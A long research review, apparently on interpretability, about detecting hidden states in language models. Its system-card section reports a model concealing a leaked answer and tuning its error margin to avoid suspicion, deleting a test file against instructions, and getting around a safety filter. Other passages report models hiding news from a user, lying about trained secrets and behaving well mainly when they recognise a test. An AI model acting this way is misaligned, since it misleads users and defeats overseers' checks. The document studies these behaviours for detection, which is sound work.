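Suppose the untrained model would write a certain insecure program with a probability of 0.001 without a request and 0.1 with one, and training raises either probability to 0.5. Training has to make the program 500 times as likely without the request, but only 5 times as likely with it, because the request already makes the program 100 times as likely. The model therefore changes less when trained with the request, and what it learns is less likely to spread to other situations.

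Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a theory of this kind on harmless traits. They trained a model on replies that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts but hardly any briefer. The theory also predicts that training reduces a trait when the prompt elicits more of it than the training replies contain, and they observed this in one case. Since the method works for brevity, which is not a moral trait, its success with insecure code is weaker evidence for the persona account than it first seems. The explanations are compatible, though, because the request may make it unnecessary for the model to adopt a malicious character.

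Inoculated models have still learned the bad behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" brought back the malicious behaviour, and "You write secure code" did too, to some extent.

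*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which models were inoculated against training that makes them claim to be Hitler. One inoculation prompt asked for the answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given. Models inoculated with it never claimed to be Hitler by default, but did so 90% of the time when given the prompt again. Inoculation with a different prompt reduced misaligned answers in general only from 11% to 6%.

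Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of such models in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five sets of bad advice, on subjects such as medicine, finance and extreme sports, always under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The smaller models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

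The researchers then tried many other system prompts and recorded the activations at the last token before the reply. The closer these were to the average activations on the training examples, the more misaligned answers the prompt produced. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Similarity between the texts of the prompts predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

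They repeated this with models that had learned to write in capital letters, a habit with no obvious link to character. The activations predicted this behaviour even better, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while the prompt texts did not help predict it. So the activations seem to reflect how strongly a prompt recalls the training situation. They may or may not also reflect a malicious character.

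Evidence about character comes from models trained without inoculation. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study of GPT-4o by Wang, la Tour and colleagues, which found sparse autoencoder features that become more active in models with emergent misalignment, meaning models that become broadly malicious after narrow training. One, the "toxic persona" feature, is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it increases or reduces the misaligned behaviour. This fits the persona account's prediction for unrequested code. To test the prediction for requested code, researchers would have to measure the same feature in both models while they write the same insecure program, a comparison that none of these studies reports.

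The wording of the inoculation prompt would matter in such a test. A helpful character could plausibly write insecure code because a user asked for it. But a system prompt that calls the assistant evil makes malice the expected behaviour, so the model may learn a malicious character that appears only under similar prompts. Models trained with either prompt behave acceptably by default, but a probe for character could give different results for the two models.

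### Audits where the organisers know the answer

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. In the game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), the objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the system that scores replies during training, by exploiting its errors. For example, the reward model supposedly gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. A model might therefore add chocolate to a cake recipe because it improves the cake or because it raises the score. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. The fourth was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

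The successful teams had several sources of evidence, including the training data, so their success doesn't show that activations alone would have been enough. Their task was also easier than finding the cause of one particular reply, because they had to find out what the model was trained to do in general.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned such games into a benchmark of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and does not admit it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with a set of tools. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. Models that learned their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents were much easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of it. Stronger training against confession also made audits harder.

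### Whether the model believes what its training implies

These tests assume that training has produced the intended cause of the output, which isn't guaranteed. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say the sky is green. The model may be lying because it still believes the sky is blue, it may have come to believe the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex without believing either. The researchers examined seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

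Researchers can also try to train a model to sincerely believe a claim. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on synthetic documents that treat a false claim as true. They then checked whether the models used the claim in related questions, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally like a true one. The models often passed these tests, but beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were fragile and were represented differently from true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues adapted the behavioural tests for their work on historical characters.

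An implanted belief may also belong only to the character the model plays. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this by training false beliefs into a model, then telling it in the system prompt that it is Qwen3 or another assistant, such as Claude. If the model asserts the false claim only when told it is Qwen3, it is probably predicting what Qwen3 would say. The same test could help with hidden anger, which might disappear when the Assistant has a different name.

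To get models that lie about verified beliefs, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave a model a system prompt that described a secret and when to deny it, and collected its responses to about 2,000 questions. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the responses, and the researchers then trained the model on them without the system prompt. One organism believes that the user is a woman. If the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it uses the feminine form "allée". If the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, and then answers that it has no information about the user's gender.

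The translation is good evidence that the denial is a lie, because the model uses the belief in a task that doesn't ask about it. The researchers also included questions about facts the model doesn't have, such as the user's age or hair colour. The model is honest when it denies knowing these, so a detector can't do well just by flagging denials.

Cooney and colleagues' probes did badly on these models, which had been trained to lie. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.5. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82. The researchers' own probe, which reads the activations after a follow-up question, scored 0.65, and two older methods scored 0.52 and 0.50. On prompted lies told by the original Qwen models, the probe and the two older methods had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. The high score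 for reading the reasoning is partly an artefact, because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Training can also make a model behave badly without lying. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two models to give the same hostile reply, but trained one to write a justification for it first. Deception probes mostly flagged only the model that didn't write a justification.

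### Is planted concealment too easy to find?

The main objection to model organisms is that narrow training leaves unusual traces in a model's activations. Researchers can find these traces by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtracting one set of activations from the other. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the difference reveals what the training was about, even when the text is unrelated to it. A probe could therefore succeed on a model organism by detecting these traces. But a commercial assistant's politeness comes from a large and varied mixture of training data, which probably leaves less obvious traces.

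The marks that fine-tuning leaves in a model are a serious problem for any method that compares the model with its earlier version, but less so for detectors built from other data. Lie detectors did worse on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, when they should have done better if marks of fine-tuning made every detector look good. A mark may also show that a model's training involved gender without showing whether a particular denial is a lie.

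Developers can also weaken the marks by mixing ordinary text into the training data. The same paper on traces reports that this removes most of them, and suggests that they come from overfitting. AuditBench shows that difficulty depends on the training method, so a detector should be tested on organisms made in several ways. Al Zami and colleagues recommend accepting an organism as a test only if the original model can't separate the lies from the honest answers by reading the transcripts.

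Some researchers work around the lack of natural examples by studying a more common behaviour. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that Liars' Bench does this by targeting lying in general instead of deception. But it is hard to know whether ordinary lies, or any planted state, resemble the rarer cases that matter most.

Success on a model organism is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a released model. Failure is more informative if there is independent evidence that the organism has the hidden state, as there is for the model that writes "allée". If a detector misses a belief that researchers planted through training and then verified, it is unlikely to be reliable on a belief that nobody planted.

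### A matched pair for hidden anger

The same design could test detectors of hidden emotion. Researchers would train two copies of a model to give the same calm replies to insults, one on stories about a calm assistant and the other on stories about an assistant that hides its anger. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some reason to expect stories to work. A model was trained on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" and then answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

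The stories should differ as little as possible. Each could include an AI assistant and a hotel clerk who are both insulted and reply in the same polite words. In one set, the clerk is secretly furious and the assistant is unbothered, and the other set swaps their moods. Both sets then use about the same words for anger and concealment, so finding traces of those words in a model can't show which set it was trained on. A third set that never mentions anyone's mood would cover the possibility that the model represents no mood at all.

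Next, the researchers would train all the copies on the same warm replies in ordinary conversations and check that the outputs match. If another language model can tell from new replies which copy wrote them, the outputs don't match closely enough. The researchers would also need a test like the French translation to confirm that the stories had worked. For instance, they could ask each copy to write the assistant's private diary after a day of rude customers and check that the diaries differ.

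The detectors should come from other data, such as Sofroniew and colleagues' story-based vector for anger and their deflection vector. Each copy would read exactly the same transcripts, so a difference in scores could only come from the weights. Training might still shift a copy's scores on every text, which the researchers can correct for by including neutral conversations:

D = (hidden anger, insult − hidden anger, neutral) − (calm, insult − calm, neutral)

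Suppose the copy with hidden anger scores 0.7 after an insult and 0.2 after a question about the weather, while the calm copy scores 0.4 and 0.1. The difference is 0.5 in the first copy and 0.3 in the second, so D is 0.2. This measure would be especially useful for interpreting the deflection vector. If that vector only means that anger would be plausible and isn't shown, it should rise about equally in both copies, and D should be close to zero. If it represents concealed anger, D should be clearly positive.

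Two copies aren't enough, because training runs also differ by chance, for example in the order of the data. With five copies of each kind, there are 252 possible sets of five top scorers among the ten. If the stories made no difference, the chance that the five copies with hidden anger would have the five highest scores is 1 in 252.

Stories are still an artificial way to make an assistant angry. A more realistic experiment would instead use the training that Marks and colleagues worry about, such as rewarding an assistant for constant eagerness towards abusive users. But then the researchers would no longer know in advance which copy, if any, was hiding anger.

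## Turning internal states into words

Researchers have to decide what a probe should detect before they build it. If they only compare a calm Assistant with a frustrated one, they may miss an Assistant that is sorry or bored. Some newer methods produce words instead of scores, so they can reveal a state that nobody thought to look for.

### Questions for a second model

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, in which one language model, the decoder, learns to answer questions about the activations of another, the target. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a commercial language model writes the training examples. Each contains an instruction for the target, such as to talk like a pirate, and a question and answer about its effect, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The target processes a conversation under the instruction, and the decoder has to answer the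 question from the resulting activations. Sometimes the decoder gets only the activations from the user's message and the reply, so it has to infer the instruction from its effect on them.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added two kinds of training data. The first consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. For the second, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the passage that produced the activations. This prediction task needs no labels, so it can use any text. The full set has about a million examples.

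An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will interpret. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation vector v. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers rescale each vector to the length of the oracle's own activations h at that placeholder and add it:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles only on activations from original models and tested them on copies fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations. On a Llama model that follows coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did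 worse than a method that uses no activations and has the model complete a user message beginning "The secret is".

The oracles often guess wrong, and they don't express uncertainty because they weren't trained to. When they were trained on LatentQA data alone, the results were also sensitive to the learning rate. An oracle identified the gender that a model secretly attributed to its user 91% of the time with the best learning rate, but only 65% with the second-best. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and model.

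### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

Activations retain the text a model has read, so an oracle could reconstruct the insult and the polite reply from them, then guess how a person in that position would feel. It might answer "frustrated but staying professional" regardless of what the model represents. Researchers call this text inversion.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced a test of whether a decoder can get information from a model's activations that is not in the input text. Researchers fine-tune the model on biographies of invented people, run it on the words "My name is Maria Silva", and ask the decoder for Maria's favourite food. The food is not in the text, so the decoder has to get it from activations that reflect what the model learned. LatentQA decoders did slightly better than chance, but the difference was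 not statistically significant.

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 invented people. Untrained copies of the open models scored about 5% and full oracles about 14%, while an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Weak oracles may not fully explain the low scores, since linear probes scored only 25% on a related dataset. But the fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about these people, so the oracles missed most of the information the models could give in their own answers.

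According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes improvements including using activations from several layers, training on text the model itself wrote, and strengthening the injection.

For the warm reply, the matched copies from the previous section would be a good test of whether an oracle only reconstructs the transcript. If it does, it should describe both Assistants the same way, and "frustrated" should not appear more often in its descriptions of the copy trained on stories of hidden anger.

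The wording of the question matters too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then reversing the options in case the oracle tends to pick the last one. Researchers could likewise ask about "calm" and "frustrated" in both orders. But that would again limit the answer to two states, so they should begin with an open question, such as how the Assistant regards the user.

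The choice of training activations may also matter. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from secret-keeping models can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle trained on activations from an Assistant that hides anger might therefore be worse at detecting anger. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by training on the original model, but if ordinary post-training produced the concealment, the base model may be the only version without it.

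### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a decoder that needs no questions with known answers. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation vector h. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when ĥ is close to h. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

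1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Initial training of both models on text summaries brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by editing them. They told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors, which made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't specify which number to write, so the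 description seems to have captured something the model used to choose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a reply with two possible causes. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's result. It might have been concealing that result, or it might have relied on its own calculation. The descriptions mentioned deception at the answer but not on the tokens before it. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. Diagrams of the model's internal features supported part of this conclusion, since they showed that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool.

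The descriptions also contain invented claims. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that true claims were more likely to recur on neighbouring tokens. However, they could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was thinking. If a verbaliser invented the claim "The Assistant is holding back irritation", neither pattern would expose it, because the claim is a general theme that suits almost any insult and the verbaliser could easily repeat it on every token.

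The researchers checked indirectly whether the descriptions reveal a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested, by changing things that ought to affect that suspicion. The descriptions mentioned testing more often during actual tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. A decoder that guesses from the text could produce both results. The researchers also steered the model's awareness of being tested, which had the expected effect. This third check is more informative because it changes the activations directly.

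The same check could work for the warm reply. Researchers could add or subtract an anger direction while the model processes a fixed transcript, then see whether the descriptions of the Assistant change.

### The words a model is disposed to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to get words from activations without a second model, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change to each number in the activations would change the final-layer vectors at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. To read an activation vector h, they compute

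softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm and W are the rescaling and the score matrix that the model applies to its own final vectors. This gives a ranked list of words that such an activation tends to make the model write, now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The averaging matters because it removes effects that are specific to one context.

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction. Activations typically contain about 25 of these directions at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations made up of those directions, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance. A natural-language description could therefore explain 80% of the variance and still leave out everything in the J-space.

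This small part has large effects on the model's answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, then swapped the vector for that item with the vector for another. Swapping only the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the part outside, which held about 93% of the variance, did so in 5%.

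Other behaviour bypasses the J-space. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in both cases. So "annoyed" could appear in the lens during the warm reply without the annoyance affecting that reply. A habit of answering rude users curtly could also operate without appearing in the lens.

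The lens shows content that the model leaves unsaid. In the blackmail test, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. Without intervention, in 71% of runs the model said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for such words, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. The unspoken recognition was therefore affecting its choices.

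The closest example to a polite reply with a hidden objection comes from a test of preferences. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then forced it to begin its answer with the option it liked less. In 88% of cases, it then argued for that option. But "BUT" was prominent in the lens just after the forced choice, much more than when the model had to pick the option it preferred. The researchers interpret this as an objection that the model doesn't voice. The lens measures inclinations to write words, so the "BUT" could also be a trace of a sentence the model was inclined to write but didn't.

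The lens and the natural-language descriptions can also give different impressions of the same behaviour. In what appears to be the same test with the rigged tool, the lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything and "secret" right after the wrong result, while deception appeared in the descriptions only later. Gurnee and colleagues trace "hiding" to the system prompt's statement that users can't see the tool's output, so a word in the lens can come from the instructions rather than from a plan to deceive.

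A list of words also doesn't show how the words fit together. If "angry" and "polite" appear before the warm reply, the user may be angry and the Assistant polite, or the Assistant may be both. Post-training makes it harder to tell whose state a word describes. On the words "all my pain is gone" in a message about a Tylenol overdose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the post-trained model but only words such as "pain" and "feels" for the base model. Gurnee and colleagues take this to be the Assistant's reaction, already present while the model reads the user's message. Such a reaction may also explain some of the fear that Sofroniew and colleagues measured on a similar user's cheerful words. The Assistant's reaction to an insult could likewise be mixed with the user's anger on the same tokens.

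Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, but this is far from an independent test of these results.

### Asking the model itself

Researchers can ask a model a direct question, such as "are you upset?", without using a decoder, but they normally have nothing to compare the answer with. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by inserting a known state. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might have injected a thought into its activations, added the vector to them, and asked whether it noticed anything.

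At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing injected, Anthropic's released models never claimed to notice an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, because the vector might just have pushed the model to write "bread". The vectors also didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no".

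Opus 4.1 recognised the injected concept much less often when Lindsey didn't explain the set-up. When asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. But only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept. This question is closer to "are you upset?" than the original one, so the 20% success rate with the set-up explained probably overstates how often a model would report a hidden mood in conversation.

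In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's earlier reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. Its answer depended on its earlier activations, as an introspective report should, but the reason it gave was false.

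Later studies found similar abilities in other models. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model spoke as a post-trained assistant, so they attribute the ability mostly to post-training. Gurnee and colleagues found that the ability depends on a few attention heads that pass J-space content from token to token. Disabling 1% of the heads in the relevant layers cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. Training can also help, as in *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), where a 7-billion-parameter model learned to report injected concepts that had not appeared in its training.

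*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment at length on large open models. The models often detected that something was unusual but could not identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". After an insult, "frustration" would be the obvious guess, so a model that had detected only that something was unusual could name the right emotion by luck. To check for this, researchers could inject the concept of joy or bread after the insult and see whether the model still reports frustration.

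### When the character has something to hide

Even without any concealment, a denial would be weak evidence. If there is an even chance that the Assistant is frustrated, and the model reports frustration 20% of the time when it is present and never otherwise, a "no" lowers the chance of frustration only from 50% to about 44% (0.4 / 0.9). A "yes" would be much stronger evidence. Even if the false-alarm rate were 3%, which is about the highest rate compatible with zero false alarms in 100 trials, a "yes" would raise the chance to 87%.

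This calculation assumes that the model misses its states at random. If the model represents the Assistant as someone who hides frustration, the Assistant will probably hide it from a questioner too, and the detection rate could be close to zero. Self-report is therefore least reliable when researchers most want to use it. Training a model to be more forthcoming may not solve this. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals reported more injected thoughts than the released versions did, but some also often claimed to notice thoughts when nobody had injected any.

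Injecting a state into a model's activations answers the objection that self-reports can never be checked. The experimenter knows which state was injected and can count how often the model reports it, whether or not the Assistant is candid. But an Assistant has no obvious reason to conceal a thought about bread, so a good score on such concepts shows that the model can report a state, not that it will report one its character wants to hide.

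Researchers could test this by injecting the concept of bread or frustration under two system prompts, one describing an Assistant that talks openly about its moods and one describing an Assistant that keeps them private. If the private Assistant reports bread as often as the open one but frustration less often, concealment is affecting its reports. If it reports both less often, the prompt may have made it less willing to answer or worse at noticing injected concepts.

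Researchers can use the J-lens to check a denial, since it doesn't depend on what the Assistant chooses to say. But Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept can bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as an instruction to think about it. Even an instruction to ignore a concept brings it in to some extent. After the question "are you upset?", the word "upset" may be in the J-space whatever the Assistant's mood, so researchers should read the lens before they ask. They should also avoid system prompts that tell the Assistant to ignore its frustration, because the instruction alone could put "frustration" in the J-space.

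## Checks on released models

Researchers who inject a concept into a model, or train it to keep a secret, know what a detector should find. When a released model answers an insult politely, nobody knows which internal state produced the reply, but its developer can still read the model's activations. The developer can compare them with what the model writes, with the results of other methods, and with activations from situations in which the suspected state is unlikely.

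Anthropic publishes such comparisons in its system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that it releases with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* was the first of these to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. Later cards describe several cases in which the same words could have had different causes.

### News that Claude kept from a user

While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.5, it had another AI model test an early version by playing both the user and the tools. In one conversation, the user asked Claude what it would most like to look up, and Claude searched for recent interpretability research. The tester returned invented reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. The system prompt had told Claude that the user wouldn't see the search results. Claude didn't mention the scandal and said the field was making interesting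 progress.

Claude may have taken the reports for a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in a tool's output to manipulate a model. It had been trained to ignore these. Or it may have been hiding the news from the user. Anthropic examined the conversation with a sparse autoencoder of about 3 million features and found signs of both. A feature for prompt injections was active on the search results, and one for ignoring them was active just before the reply. A feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active, as was one for "fake explanations" as the reply went on.

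The two causes are compatible, and Anthropic concludes that Claude recognised the reports as planted but represented its silence about them as concealment. The same combination appeared in several training transcripts, including one where Claude ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters. Few users would feel deceived by that silence, so the feature can be active when nobody is lying.

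This feature is also active on stories about concealment, so its activity alone doesn't show who is concealing something. Anthropic also had the model continue the transcript in other voices, such as that of someone analyzing the conversation. In 12 of 30 such analyses, the model noted that the omission could count as deceptive. This is consistent with the feature activity, but a model may judge a reply deceptive when rereading it even if it didn't represent the reply that way while writing it.

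Another feature, for fraud and deception, often activated when a user asked Claude to play a human character, even in harmless call-centre practice. Anthropic suggests the model may have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive, but can't rule out that it represented it as deceptive. An Assistant that acts cheerful as part of its job might activate the same feature, whether or not it is hiding frustration.

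### Accident, cover-up or workaround

Internal readings can also help tell an accident from a deliberate act. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in a system card in April 2026, was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The search would have looked the same if the model had been looking for the answer. But Anthropic found no suspicious features active while the model wrote the search. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active only after the answer appeared.

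The model then submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak. It also widened the number's margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active at that point. The motive is already clear from the written reasoning here, so the features are most informative at the earlier step, where the text leaves the motive unclear.

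In another case the methods disagreed. A safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then planned a script that let the user add the setting at launch. Features for secrecy and evasion were active while it wrote the plan, but a verbaliser's descriptions of the activations portrayed the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the two results by interpreting the features as a sign that the model was getting around a check, not that it thought this was wrong. If that is correct, even a feature that accurately detects concealment doesn't show what the character thinks of it.

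An active feature may not be promoting the behaviour it represents. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature for unsafe code in a session where the model was searching for login credentials, the model more often refused to continue. The feature seems to also represent some of the disapproval associated with unsafe code, so it can be active when the model is about to stop.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

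A model may behave well, for example by answering an abusive user politely, because it treats the situation as a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations of being tested were also highly active on some evaluations and became more active during training, and that suppressing them moderately increased bad behaviour. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training material that it thought had encouraged such suspicion. Suppressing the representations in that model had a smaller effect, and suppressing random features sometimes had a similar effect.

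Anthropic estimated how often Mythos Preview recognises a test without mentioning it. It took conversations from its automated behavioural tests, removed those whose instructions mentioned evaluation or monitoring, and ran a verbaliser on the colon before each reply. Of the model's turns, 83.0% showed no sign that it recognised a test, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed recognition, mostly unstated. In one conversation, a credit union customer hinted at suicide, and Mythos Preview gently offered a crisis line number. The model's written reasoning treated the customer as a person who might be in danger, but the verbaliser's output described the conversation as an AI safety test.

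A verbaliser can guess from the text, and staged conversations often look staged. As a control, Anthropic ran the same method on about 2,700 turns from its employees' coding sessions and found unstated recognition in only seven (roughly 0.3%). If the verbaliser were wrong equally often on the test conversations, only about 4% of the turns it flagged there would be false alarms. But ordinary coding sessions look much less like tests than a conversation with a suicidal customer does, and Anthropic acknowledges that the false-alarm rate may be higher when more is at stake. Real conversations with people in distress would be a better control.

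A probe that Anthropic built from prompts with and without phrases such as "this is a test" agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. The verbaliser also disagreed with the sparse autoencoder features in a training task where the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify such files. The verbaliser mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but no feature for graders appeared. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here because it mentioned the grader so often, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to learn the feature. However, the system prompt mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the verbaliser could have inferred a grader from the text each time.

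### Emotion scores in 6,000 evaluations

Sofroniew and colleagues used their emotion vectors to score transcripts from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they ranked the transcripts by average score on the Assistant's turns and read the top fifty.

In one example, a user asks for ways to keep young, low-income players spending money on a game of chance. The "angry" score is high while Claude lists the harms in its reasoning, somewhat lower during the refusal, and much lower when Claude asks whether it can help with something else. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that refusing may have resolved the tension. But these vectors track the emotion at each point in the text, so the score could also fall on a polite sentence even if the model still represented the Assistant as angry.

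In other transcripts the emotion is hardly visible in the words, which a person could write either calmly or while upset. The "desperate" score rose when Claude noted, in a long programming session, that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The "frustrated" score was high in a training task where a word processor numbered a list "1" instead of "1." and Claude wrote, in a matter-of-fact tone, that it would add the full stop.

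The survey shows that the vectors respond to recognisable situations outside the stories used to build them. It can't show how common those situations are, because it includes only the transcripts with the highest scores. Readers given fifty transcripts labelled "frustrated" are also likely to find frustration in them. A stricter check would mix in transcripts with average scores and hide the labels from the readers.

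### Brooding after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. They gave both models neutral and emotionally charged questions, and measured the same emotion vectors at the colon before the reply. After post-training, the model scored higher on "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad", and lower on "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate".

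Much of the base model's pattern of emotion scores remained. Across emotions, the two models' scores correlated at r = 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on charged ones. The changes in scores were similar for both kinds of question (r = 0.90) but somewhat larger for charged ones.

The shift could mean that post-training has made the Assistant a gloomier character. It could also mean that the model is preparing more sober replies, or that it represents an unhappy Assistant who hides more. These readings lead to different expectations:

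| Reading | What the replies should look like | What the scores should do when both models read the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| A gloomier character | Gloomier across many tasks | Stay different |
| A more sober tone | More sober | Become similar |
| More concealment | No gloomier, despite the higher scores | Stay different, perhaps with more deflection |

The published replies are evidence against concealment because they express the gloom openly. When a user calls Claude basically perfect, the base model's reply describes feeling flattered, while the post-trained model's reply describes slight discomfort with such praise. When a user asks about Anthropic retiring its models, the base model's reply accepts the prospect, while the post-trained model's reply calls something about it unsettling. The shift also appears on neutral questions, where the Assistant has little to conceal.

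A change of tone has more support. The differences grow in the later layers, which Sofroniew and colleagues associate with the tone of the coming reply. Anthropic also had the base and final versions of a different model, Mythos Preview, read the same coding transcripts and found mostly similar emotion scores. Coding transcripts may not bring out much emotion, so the same comparison on insults would be more informative.

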